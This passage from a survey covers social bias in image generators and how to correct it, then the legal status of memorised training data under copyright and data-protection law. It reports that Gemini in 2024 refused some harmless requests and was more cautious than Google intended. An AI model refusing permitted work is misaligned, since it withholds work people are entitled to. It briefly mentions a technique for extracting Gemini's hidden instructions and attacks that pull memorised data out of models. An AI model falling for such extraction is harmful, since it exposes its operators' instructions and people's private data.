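The results for explanations are weaker. The score can't be negative, so even a fair model gets a positive one by chance. For each term, the researchers compared explanations for about 100 men and 100 women and recorded which was more technical. A set of 100 coin tosses is, on average, about 4 points away from an equal split, and 15 of the 20 models scored below 4 for gender. A few scored well above 10, which chance can't easily explain.

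These audits mostly cover gender and race. *BiasDora* (2024) also looked for negative associations with other groups and found strong disability bias in GPT-4o and LLaVA, so a model that scores well on gender bias tests may still be biased against other groups.

### What should the output look like?

Researchers disagree about which baseline an audit should use. Gupta and Brown, like Bianchi and colleagues, compare pictures of jobs with the US workforce. This seems reasonable for someone who wants a realistic picture of a profession, but a job title doesn't always identify a single statistic. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor or a maid, and in the United States women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids. Gupta and Brown used 46%. Their figure of 48% for scientists combines physicists, about 20% of whom are women, with psychologists, about 75% of whom are. American figures may also be wrong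 for a user in India or Brazil.

Seshadri and colleagues count any departure from an equal split as bias, which avoids these choices but makes an accurate picture of the workforce count as biased. If a generator matched Gupta and Brown's labour statistics exactly for all 20 jobs, its average distance from an equal split would be 31 points, slightly worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Whether models have improved also depends on the baseline. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is no closer to an equal split than version 1.5, but its overall share of women is about 7 points closer to the workforce figure.

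The dispute over baselines matters less for the overall skew. Women's average share across the 20 jobs is about 50% in the labour statistics, so under either baseline about half of all the pictures should show men, but 76% did.

People who accept current workforce statistics as a baseline can defend a generator that draws mostly male mechanics. Those who prefer equal shares of men and women reply that such pictures help keep the job male, and that a generator used by millions of people shouldn't add to the imbalance. Measurements can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides want different things from the pictures. Established bias measures also agreed only partly with people's ratings when Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev, in *BAFIS*.

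For a prompt such as "a person", there are no labour statistics to compare the images with. Balestrio objects to a neutral word having a standard face. A single picture has to show somebody, so a generator can avoid a default only by varying the people across many pictures. How much they should vary is still an open question, but a set of pictures in which 96% of people are white is far from both the makeup of the world's population and equal shares for each group.

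For some prompts, any choice of demographic proportions in the generated images would be harmful. Bianchi and colleagues argue that a generator can't draw "the face of a poor person" without making dangerous assumptions, because poverty isn't a facial feature. Even images that matched real demographic statistics would teach viewers to infer poverty from someone's face.

The standard that demographics should not influence a model's output is easier to apply to image-reading models, since a user's face is irrelevant to an explanation of linear algebra. Hirota and colleagues allow a model to give a story's main character the user's gender, but not to choose the character's job based on that gender. They left age out of their tests because a child may need a simpler explanation.

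## Correcting social bias after training

If 98% of the pilots that a generator draws are men, a developer can't fix this by deleting one picture, because the pattern comes from a great many pictures, most of them accurate photographs of real pilots. The developer can't remove the model's knowledge of gender either, because without it the model couldn't draw "a woman flying a plane". There is also no agreed target, because any choice depends on values as well as facts, as *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) acknowledges.

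### Removing a direction from the embeddings

One approach treats gender or race as a direction in a matching model's embeddings and removes it. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, took this idea from earlier work on word embeddings and applied it to CLIP's text encoder. They embedded prompts that describe the attribute, such as "a photo of a male", and made these embeddings the columns of a matrix *A*. They then multiplied every text embedding by a projection matrix:

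*P*₀ = *I* − *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ

The identity matrix *I* leaves an embedding unchanged, and the second term takes away whatever part of it lies along the columns of *A*.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an example in which each embedding has only two numbers, and the table adds invented labels to them. The first number is 1 for a hospital and −1 for anywhere else. The second is 1 more than the first for a woman and 1 less for a man.

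| Picture | Original | After projection | *LEACE*'s alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a hospital | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man in a hospital | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman elsewhere | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man elsewhere | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average is (0, 1) for women and (0, −1) for men, so the gender direction is (0, 1), and projection sets the second number to zero. Nothing now distinguishes women from men, but the hospital can still be read from the first number. The alternative in *LEACE* is to copy the first number into the second. This removes gender just as completely and changes the embeddings less, with an average squared change of 1 instead of 2.

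The example works because half of each group is in a hospital. If the data contained only women in hospitals and men elsewhere, the gender direction would be (1, 2), and projection would turn both pictures into (0, 0), removing the hospital information along with the gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) makes the general point that when an attribute is statistically tied to the content worth keeping, no method can fully erase the attribute and fully preserve the content.

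Chuang and colleagues tested plain projection on a large CLIP model that sorted celebrity photographs into blond and dark hair. They measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour it classified worst. Plain projection widened the gap from 14.9 to 15.9 percentage points. They then adjusted the projection matrix so that pairs such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" ended up close together. This calibrated version cut the gap to 10.1 points, and average accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 86.2%.

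The gain varied between models and tasks. When the researchers searched a collection of faces with neutral prompts, calibration halved the gender skew in the smaller of two CLIP models, from 0.206 to 0.102 (0 means equal shares), but barely changed it in the larger one. For race, it helped the larger model more. They also calculated a matrix from 80 professions and tested it in Stable Diffusion v2.1 on 20 others. Their results imply a small improvement, with the more common gender's average share of the pictures falling from about 79% to 75%.

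*FairImagen* (2025) also edits prompt embeddings and has a setting for how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer made the people in the pictures more varied, but could make the pictures less accurate and lower in quality.

### What a classifier can still recover

A single direction in CLIP's embedding space holds very little of the model's information about gender. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict a person's gender from CLIP's embeddings of face photographs, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated these steps with new classifiers. They did the same for race and age. The table shows the accuracy of a new classifier after these removals.

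| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 for gender | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 for gender | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 10 for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 10 for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| (Random guessing) | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing gender information did almost no damage to information about race and age, but removing age information did a lot of damage to the other attributes and even hid gender better than removing gender information did. A developer therefore can't assume that correcting for one attribute won't affect the others.

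These classifiers are linear, and a nonlinear one may recover more. Suppose women's embeddings are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but multiplying the two numbers in each embedding gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls removal that also defeats nonlinear classifiers "largely an open problem".

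Simai and colleagues propose a solution for text models. One network rewrites the embedding without the attribute, and a second rebuilds the original from the rewritten version and the attribute's label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the rewritten version is statistically independent of the attribute, no classifier can recover the attribute and nothing else is lost. Actual training only approaches these conditions. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the data, but gender is rarely independent of jobs.

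It is less clear how much it matters that gender can still be recovered. An earlier method, SFID, takes the 100 of CLIP's 512 numbers that best predict gender and replaces them with neutral averages. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a classifier could still identify gender 94.0% of the time afterwards. Yet SFID cut the gender skew in CLIP's search results from 0.172 to 0.074, almost as much as removing five directions did (0.070). The search scores varied a lot between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a model can apparently keep information about gender and use it less.

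A biased encoder doesn't always make the finished product biased. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that when developers connect different CLIP models to a frozen language model, training makes the resulting representations converge, which weakens any effect of the original CLIP model's bias. Removing gender from an encoder also doesn't remove the associations in the language model or generator attached to it, so developers have to test how the finished product behaves, whatever a classifier finds in the embeddings.

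### Learned prompts and fine-tuning

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) adds learned tokens to the text prompt rather than deleting parts of the embedding, on the grounds that deletion always loses useful information. Training adjusts these tokens so that the similarity scores between text and pictures reveal less about the group a person belongs to.

Zhao and colleagues compared learned prompts with two other methods: removing five directions, and DeAR, which trains a small module to correct image embeddings. The first two results columns are for a CLIP model and the last two are for SDXL.

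| Correction | Gender gap in recognising occupations | Gender skew in search | Wrong gender when the prompt specified one | Share of the more common gender when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 0.172 | 2.4% | 83.3% |
| Learned prompt | 10.6 | 0.150 | 42.5% | 82.8% |
| DeAR | 10.4 | 0.139 | 44.6% | 99.9% |
| Five directions removed | 9.9 | 0.070 | 0.8% | 78.7% |

Learned prompts slightly reduced the skew in one CLIP model with almost no loss of accuracy, but with them SDXL often drew a man when asked for a woman, or the reverse. DeAR made SDXL draw nearly everyone as the same gender. Both methods were probably a poor fit for an image generator because their developers built them to score pictures against text. Even in search, learned prompts didn't help consistently, since they increased the skew in another CLIP model.

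Removing five directions did best on every measure in the table and lowered CLIP's accuracy by about one point. The more common gender still made up 78.7% of SDXL's pictures. With ten pictures per job, a generator that picked men and women with equal probability would average about 62%, so most of the imbalance remained. The occupation figures also need some caution, because the formula printed in the paper can't give a value above about 4 points with 52 occupations. The researchers probably measured something else, such as the difference in accuracy within each occupation.

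Fine-tuning changes the model itself, often with *counterfactual* examples, which are copies of training examples with the person's gender swapped. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder this way reduced the gender gap to 0.00 on one set of tests and 0.08 on another. In PaliGemma 2, an image-reading model, correcting the text side worked best. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), which edits features inside the encoders, found that one version of CLIP improved more from edits to its text encoder and another from edits to its image encoder. The benefits didn't simply add up when both encoders were edited. A developer therefore has to work out the correction again for each model.

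The effect on picture quality also varies. *LightFair* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and its pictures for ordinary prompts looked almost identical to the original model's, although only 16 prompts were checked. *Debias Anything* (2026) reports results for a generator of celebrity faces at two settings, one that favours quality and one that favours balance. For gender, the balance setting reduced the distance from an equal split from 0.057 to 0.008 with no loss of quality. For eyeglasses, the distance fell from 0.183 to 0.065, but the quality score worsened from 45.4 to 59.8 (lower is better). *FairFlow* (2026) compared several methods on recent generators. FairDiffusion achieved the best gender balance but caused large drops in picture quality, while another method preserved quality but barely improved the balance.

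### Rewriting the user's prompt

Some companies have used the simpler remedy of adding diversity to the prompt before the generator receives it. OpenAI started doing this in July 2022 for prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

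ChatGPT rewrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) scores how well the rewritten prompts met the company's guidelines. Giving ChatGPT better instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, partly because the extra step made the service slower. It also reported that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

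Prompt rewriting carries over easily between generators because it changes only text. *Who Defines Fairness?* lets the user declare a target, and its rewritten prompts brought four generators closer to equal shares. But the language model that rewrites the prompts can itself be biased. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found stronger demographic skew in generators built on language models than in conventional ones, and traced some of it to their built-in instructions. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) points out that users usually can't see the rewriting or turn it off, and that audits of finished pictures can't show whether a stereotype came from the rewriter or the generator.

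### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people with the Imagen 2 generator. Users soon found that requests for a medieval British king or a German soldier in 1943 produced people of several races. Gemini also refused some harmless requests.

Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that AI specialist Peter Gostev had shared a way to make Gemini reveal its instructions about two weeks earlier. He observed that Gemini explicitly added different ethnicities to users' prompts. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of the terms Gemini seemed to insert. Some critics accused Google of discriminating against white people, while others objected that some of the pictures erased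 the history of racial discrimination.

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but hadn't allowed for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes and better launch procedures.

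There is a good case that adding diversity to prompts was a reasonable remedy that Google applied crudely. OpenAI had been doing it for a year and a half without a comparable scandal, and Ars Technica suggests that Google could simply tell the system not to do it for historical subjects. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that rewriting prompts to suit their context gave a better balance between variety and plausibility.

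The general objection to this remedy is that the rewriter has to decide, for every prompt, whether the people in the image should vary. *Beyond Overcorrection* also found that existing methods often add variety where it doesn't belong, so the mistake wasn't unique to Google. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a trade-off between diversity instructions and factual accuracy.

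DALL·E 3 may also have made few historical errors partly because OpenAI added so little diversity. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) tested prompts with a predictable answer, such as "the founding fathers", and DALL·E 3 showed the expected people 92% of the time. But for open prompts about one person, it drew men 86% of the time and white people 90% of the time. A generator that draws white men by default will get the founding fathers right whether or not it uses the context. GPT-4o's generator did better on both tests, with 97% on the predictable prompts and 79% men and 67% white people on the open ones. Variety can therefore increase without adding historical errors, but GPT-4o's is a different kind of generator, so better prompt rewriting may not explain the improvement.

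The historical errors look like a fixable fault in one system. It is harder to decide how varied the people should be when the prompt is just "a person", and Google doesn't seem to have settled this. Balestri found that its Nano Banana generator still drew almost only white people for such prompts two years later. OpenAI's progress since 2025 is hard to follow because its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 contain no figures for gender or race.

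### Bias and memorisation compared

Several weaknesses of these remedies also affect the removal of memorised pictures. Information can survive after the usual test stops detecting it. For example, pruned generators still reproduced photographs when given adjusted embeddings. A fix that works for one input or task may fail for another. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out a projection or a rewriting step as easily as an output filter.

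Information that survives correction matters more for memorisation than for bias. A stored photograph is a risk because someone might extract it, so a single successful recovery can be a serious failure. Information about gender causes harm only through how the model uses it. Partial success is also worth more when correcting bias. Cutting the share of pilots shown as men from 98% to 70% would be a clear improvement, whereas a private photograph that appears in 70% of attempts is still exposed.

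Social bias is usually easier to detect than memorisation. A hundred ordinary pictures of pilots are enough to reveal a strong bias, but a developer may never try the one prompt that brings out a stored photograph. It is harder to tell when bias has been corrected. Developers can, at least in principle, compare a model that has unlearned a photograph with one retrained without it. Retraining on balanced data provides a similar standard for bias only after someone has decided what counts as balanced.

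Work on one problem can also make another worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes removing near-duplicates from the training data to reduce copying, and filtering out sexual and violent pictures. After the filtering, models sometimes drew more men and fewer women, so OpenAI had to make a further correction. For DALL·E 3 it loosened its broadest filters, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

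## Whether a trained model legally contains the work or the personal data

If an image generator has memorised a photographer's picture, a filter can stop it from showing the picture. But the photographer can make the developer stop keeping and distributing the model only if the law treats its parameters as a copy of the picture. If it does, every download of an open-weight model may be a new infringement, and an American court could order the copies destroyed under section 503 of the US Copyright Act. Similarly, if the parameters hold someone's personal data, European law may entitle that person to have it erased from the model, and blocking the outputs may not be enough.

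The two most important copyright rulings came a week apart in November 2025, from London and Munich, and they reached opposite results.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses news and stock photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, it had dropped its most direct copyright claims. According to the High Court judge, Joanna Smith, Getty dropped the claim about training because it accepted that it had no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. The filter covered only the prompts in evidence.

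The remaining claim concerned the model itself. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", and an article made abroad counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the model's parameters in the UK would have been an infringement, because training had copied its photographs onto servers and these copies had shaped the parameters. This argument did not depend on whether the model still contained any photograph, and Getty expressly did not claim that it did.

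Smith agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file can be an infringing copy. But she held that the article must still be a copy of the work. In the earlier case *Sony v Ball*, a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the short time that it contained the copied work. Stable Diffusion's parameters had never contained any of Getty's photographs, so the claim failed.

The evidence on storage was less one-sided than this result suggests. An expert witness, Professor Brox, compared the 220 terabytes of LAION-5B with the 3.44 gigabytes of Stable Diffusion's parameters and concluded that the model could not have stored all its training pictures. That is right, but it could still have stored some of them. The roughly hundred pictures that researchers extracted from version 1.4 would take up less than 4 megabytes in the model's own compressed format, at two bytes per number,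 which is about a thousandth of the size of the parameters. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of memorised pictures, but Smith noted that nobody had shown this for any of Getty's pictures.

It is therefore unclear what she would have decided about a photograph that the model had demonstrably memorised. Her test seems to allow such a claim, but her description of the parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training suggests she might have rejected it.

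Smith (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* in December 2025, because reasonable lawyers could differ on the point and no court had considered it. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its other claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), and no judgment seems to have appeared yet.

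A win for Getty might have a limited effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability sends the parameters to the UK only when someone downloads the model, whereas its web service runs on servers abroad. Smith had found that, if she was wrong about the law, downloads, perhaps millions of them, would count as imports, but use of the hosted service would not. Stability could then withdraw the downloads and keep serving British users from abroad. Developers would have a reason to prefer hosted models, which are easier to filter but can't be examined by outside researchers for memorised pictures.

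### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The case was about the text models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but its reasoning could easily apply to images.

The court first had to decide whether the models had memorised the lyrics. According to the headnotes of the published ruling, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish this by comparing the original with the model's output for a simple prompt, so GEMA didn't need access to the parameters. The court then held that memorised lyrics are a reproduction under German copyright law, because the model holds them in a fixed physical form and prompting can indirectly make them perceptible again.

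OpenAI's best defence was the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them. According to the headnotes in LG München I (2025), this exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not those that end up in the model. PwC's *LG München* explains why the judges refused to extend it to copies in the model. The exception is based on the assumption that someone is only extracting information, which doesn't compete with the work. A copy inside a model threatens the author's income, and the exception provides no payment. If it applied, authors would bear the whole risk of memorisation, although it comes entirely from the developer's side.

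The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. Responsibility can pass to a user who provokes a copy, but a simple request doesn't count as provocation. By this standard, the developer would probably be responsible for the Lotz portrait, which appeared when researchers entered only her name, but probably not for a copy that appeared only after a search through thousands of adjusted embeddings.

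Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted GEMA an injunction, damages and information about the use of the lyrics, but rejected a separate claim about the false attribution of altered lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter would keep the lyrics out of the model's outputs but would not stop the model from storing them. OpenAI could remove the lyrics from the model, buy a licence or perhaps keep the model on servers outside Germany. The last option is much the same way out as Stability's.

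The ruling is not final, because OpenAI's appeal is pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory stresses that the ruling covers only the nine lyrics.

### Where the two rulings differ

| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant said about the parameters | They did not hold its photographs | They held the lyrics |
| Evidence of memorisation | None for any Getty photograph | Simple prompts returned much of the lyrics word for word |
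| Question about the model | Is a model an "infringing copy" because of how its developer made it? | Are memorised lyrics in a model a reproduction? |
| Answer | No, because it never held a copy | Yes, because users can get the lyrics back out |
| Effect of blocking outputs | Helped to end the claim about outputs | Leaves the copy in the model |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each claimant set out to prove. Both courts asked whether the model held a copy. Getty conceded that it did not, while GEMA proved that it did, so a British claimant with evidence like GEMA's might do much better than Getty.

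The judges did, however, understand storage differently. Smith reasoned that the parameters don't store works because they encode patterns. The Munich judges thought that a pattern stores the lyrics if the lyrics can be recovered from it. The technical evidence on memorised pictures fits the Munich view better, because a model can learn general patterns and also keep near-exact copies of particular pictures.

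### Gemini's summaries and Midjourney's characters

The Munich court mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, that could settle some of these points for the whole European Union. The publisher Like Company sued Google after Google's Gemini chatbot summarised a news article. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such a response communicates the article to the public, whether training is a reproduction, whether the text-mining exception covers it, and whether the provider is liable for what the chatbot produces in response to a user's prompt. An Advocate General gave the Court of Justice non-binding advice in 2026, but the court's judgment would bind every national court in the EU.

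The case is an awkward test of what a model contains because a chatbot that can look up web pages may repeat an article it has just retrieved. Output that closely matches the article therefore doesn't show that the article is in the model's parameters.

Disney and Universal's case against Midjourney, still undecided in July 2026, is also mainly about outputs. The studios don't need to prove that the model holds a copy of any particular film still, because a new picture of Yoda can infringe copyright in the character. In their complaint, they ask the court to stop Midjourney from offering its service without measures that prevent copying, and argue that the company already has similar measures against violence and nudity. The studios might therefore accept a good filter. If they win on outputs alone, the court may never have to decide whether the model's parameters are a copy.

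### The scholarly dispute

US copyright law defines a "copy" as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, with a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorised a work meets this definition. A JPEG file is a copy of a picture because software can display it, even though nobody can see the picture by reading the file's bytes. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music because they were parts of a machine rather than something to read, but Congress changed the law the following year.

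On this view, it doesn't matter that a memorised picture is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, because the definition depends on what someone can get out of an object. Pruning methods have failed to find a single place where Stable Diffusion keeps a photograph, which makes the photograph harder to remove but would not be a defence in court.

The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked this kind of argument by saying that a toothpick also "contains" today's *New York Times*, if you measure its length precisely enough and convert the number into text. The comparison fails for the Lotz portrait because a woman's name contains too little information to specify a photograph, whereas the person who decides where to measure the toothpick supplies all the information. The comparison is stronger when the input is an adjusted embedding, which can describe a picture that the model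 never memorised.

Another objection is that section 503 lists copies separately from moulds, film negatives and other articles used to make copies, so a model might be a kind of mould and not a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a negative is both a copy and an article used to make copies. It is hard to imagine a court letting someone sell negatives of a copyrighted photograph on the grounds that they aren't prints.

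In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) take seriously the point that a JPEG opens the same way every time, with no extra information from the user, while nobody can list what a model has memorised or say which prompt will bring it out. They don't think the statute requires a copy to work as a JPEG does, but they expect courts to care a great deal about the difference. They predict a functional test, under which a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs.

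Cooper co-wrote both papers, and their positions conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier paper interprets the statute's definition while the later one predicts what judges will do. Lemley and Cooper call the outcome they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. They disclose that Lemley has represented defendants in three of the cases they discuss, those against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026. A functional test would help such defendants, but Lemley and Cooper don't recommend it.

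The choice of test affects how much of a work a model counts as containing. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only a small part of the book could be extracted within 100,000 tries. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition covers all the memorised text. A functional test would cover at most the part that could be extracted, and possibly much less, since extraction that takes up to 100,000 tries is hardly straightforward.

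The functional test is attractive because a copy nobody can access does the author little harm. But it makes a model's legal status depend on which extraction methods are known. When researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word could make it output training text, its parameters hadn't changed, yet under this test the discovery could have turned a lawful model into an infringing copy.

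*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that whether a model has memorised a work doesn't settle whether it has infringed copyright, or vice versa. It says that many extraction studies don't distinguish memorisation, a technical property of a model, from copying in the legal sense, and that courts have relied on such research anyway. For example, a model that reproduces Hokusai's *Great Wave* has memorised it, but the copyright expired long ago. The Darth Vader pictures, on the other hand, may infringe copyright without being memorised.

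A model that has memorised a copyrighted work is not necessarily illegal. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether it is, and in the United States fair use may excuse the copy. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training text models on books was fair use, and one of them stressed that the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. A judge in Delaware rejected fair use for a legal research tool that competed with its source. American courts have generally rejected the claim that a model infringes just because its developer trained it on copyrighted works, but according to Lemley and Cooper none has yet decided whether a model is itself a copy.

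### Personal data in the parameters

European data protection law defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. A single fact is enough to count as personal data, so the law has no "substantial portion" test, which is hard to apply to something as short as a two-word name.

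The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this definition to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain in the parameters even though nobody can read it there directly. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must judge this case by case, taking into account everything the developer or anyone else might reasonably try.

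The Board expects developers to support a claim of anonymity with documents and tests, including tests for membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction of training data. If the documents don't show that the anonymisation measures work, a regulator can conclude that the developer hasn't met its obligations. Requiring developers to produce this evidence matters most for private people, who can rarely prove that a model holds their data. For example, someone whose résumé is in CommonPool has no realistic way to show that a model memorised it.

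Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view five months earlier, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). The commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. The commissioner also argued that extraction attacks usually take too much effort to count as a means reasonably likely to be used. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model behind it, and a company could lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

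The Hamburg argument is weaker for the models discussed here. Splitting a name into tokens doesn't stop a model from reassembling it, and the argument about tokens has little bearing on an image generator that returns a woman's portrait when someone types her name. The Hamburg argument is stronger for a private person who appears in one picture among billions, where even researchers with access to the model usually find nothing. The Board's approach can handle both cases because it depends on test results rather than a general theory of what models are.

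If a model does hold personal data, the *right to erasure* in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may apply. A person can use this right when, for example, they have withdrawn their consent or successfully objected, or when the developer had no lawful basis for using the data. Freedom of expression can outweigh it. The regulation doesn't specify how to erase something from a neural network. The European Data Protection Board mentions unlearning as one possible response to people who report that a model reproduces their data. It also says that regulators can order a developer to delete an unlawfully used dataset or, in serious cases, the model.

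### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photographs and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops, had similar terms.

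The FTC's deletion orders are meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it should not have used, whether or not the model contains anyone's photograph. Getty made a similar argument in London, that the way Stability had made its model was enough to make the model infringing, but lost because the British statute requires a copy. The companies in the FTC cases agreed to their terms, so the settlements don't show that a court would impose the same terms on an unwilling developer. The settlements also involved fairly small, specialised systems. Deleting a model trained on billions of web pictures would cost its developer far more, and a court would probably hesitate to order that over a few photographs.

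### What would count as compliance

The table shows how each standard would apply to a developer whose hosted model has memorised a photograph of a person. Some entries are predictions, because no court or regulator has ruled on the point.

| Standard | What the developer has to achieve | Is a filter enough? | Is approximate unlearning enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG München I | No copy in the outputs or in the model | No | Perhaps, if simple prompts no longer return the picture |
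| Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition | Nobody can reconstruct the picture by any means | No | Only if no attack recovers it |
| Lemley and Cooper's predicted test | The picture is not straightforward to extract | Possibly | Probably |
| European Data Protection Board | Extraction is very unlikely, directly or through queries | Not by itself | Possibly, with tests to support it |
| Hamburg commissioner | No unlawful personal data in the outputs | Probably | Not required |
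| FTC settlements | The model no longer exists | No | No |

A filter can help a hosted model meet the European Data Protection Board's standard, though it may not be enough by itself. It lowers the chance that a query will bring out a memorised photograph, and outsiders can't attack the parameters directly if the operator keeps them secure. On an open-weight model, a filter helps very little because anyone can remove it.

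The Munich court's method of proof, a simple prompt, is a fair way to show that a model has memorised something, but it is a poor test of whether the material has been removed. After pruning with Wanda, captions no longer produced any copies, but adjusted embeddings still reproduced most of the images. A developer could present the caption results to a court as proof of removal, and a claimant without a technical expert might be unable to rebut them.

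Under the Board's opinion, the same developer would also have to report the attacks. Fine-tuning against adjusted embeddings left few pictures recoverable, and an attacker already needed a copy of the picture, so a regulator could reasonably call the remaining risk very small. However, longer searches recovered more pictures, and the Board has not set a numerical limit for that risk or listed the attacks a developer must try.

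None of these standards deals well with copies of a model that people have already downloaded. European law requires a company that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others about an erasure request, but those steps may amount to a notice on a download page. Stability has retired the versions of Stable Diffusion at issue in the London case, but anyone who downloaded version 1.4 in 2022 can still type in Ann Graham Lotz's name and get her portrait.
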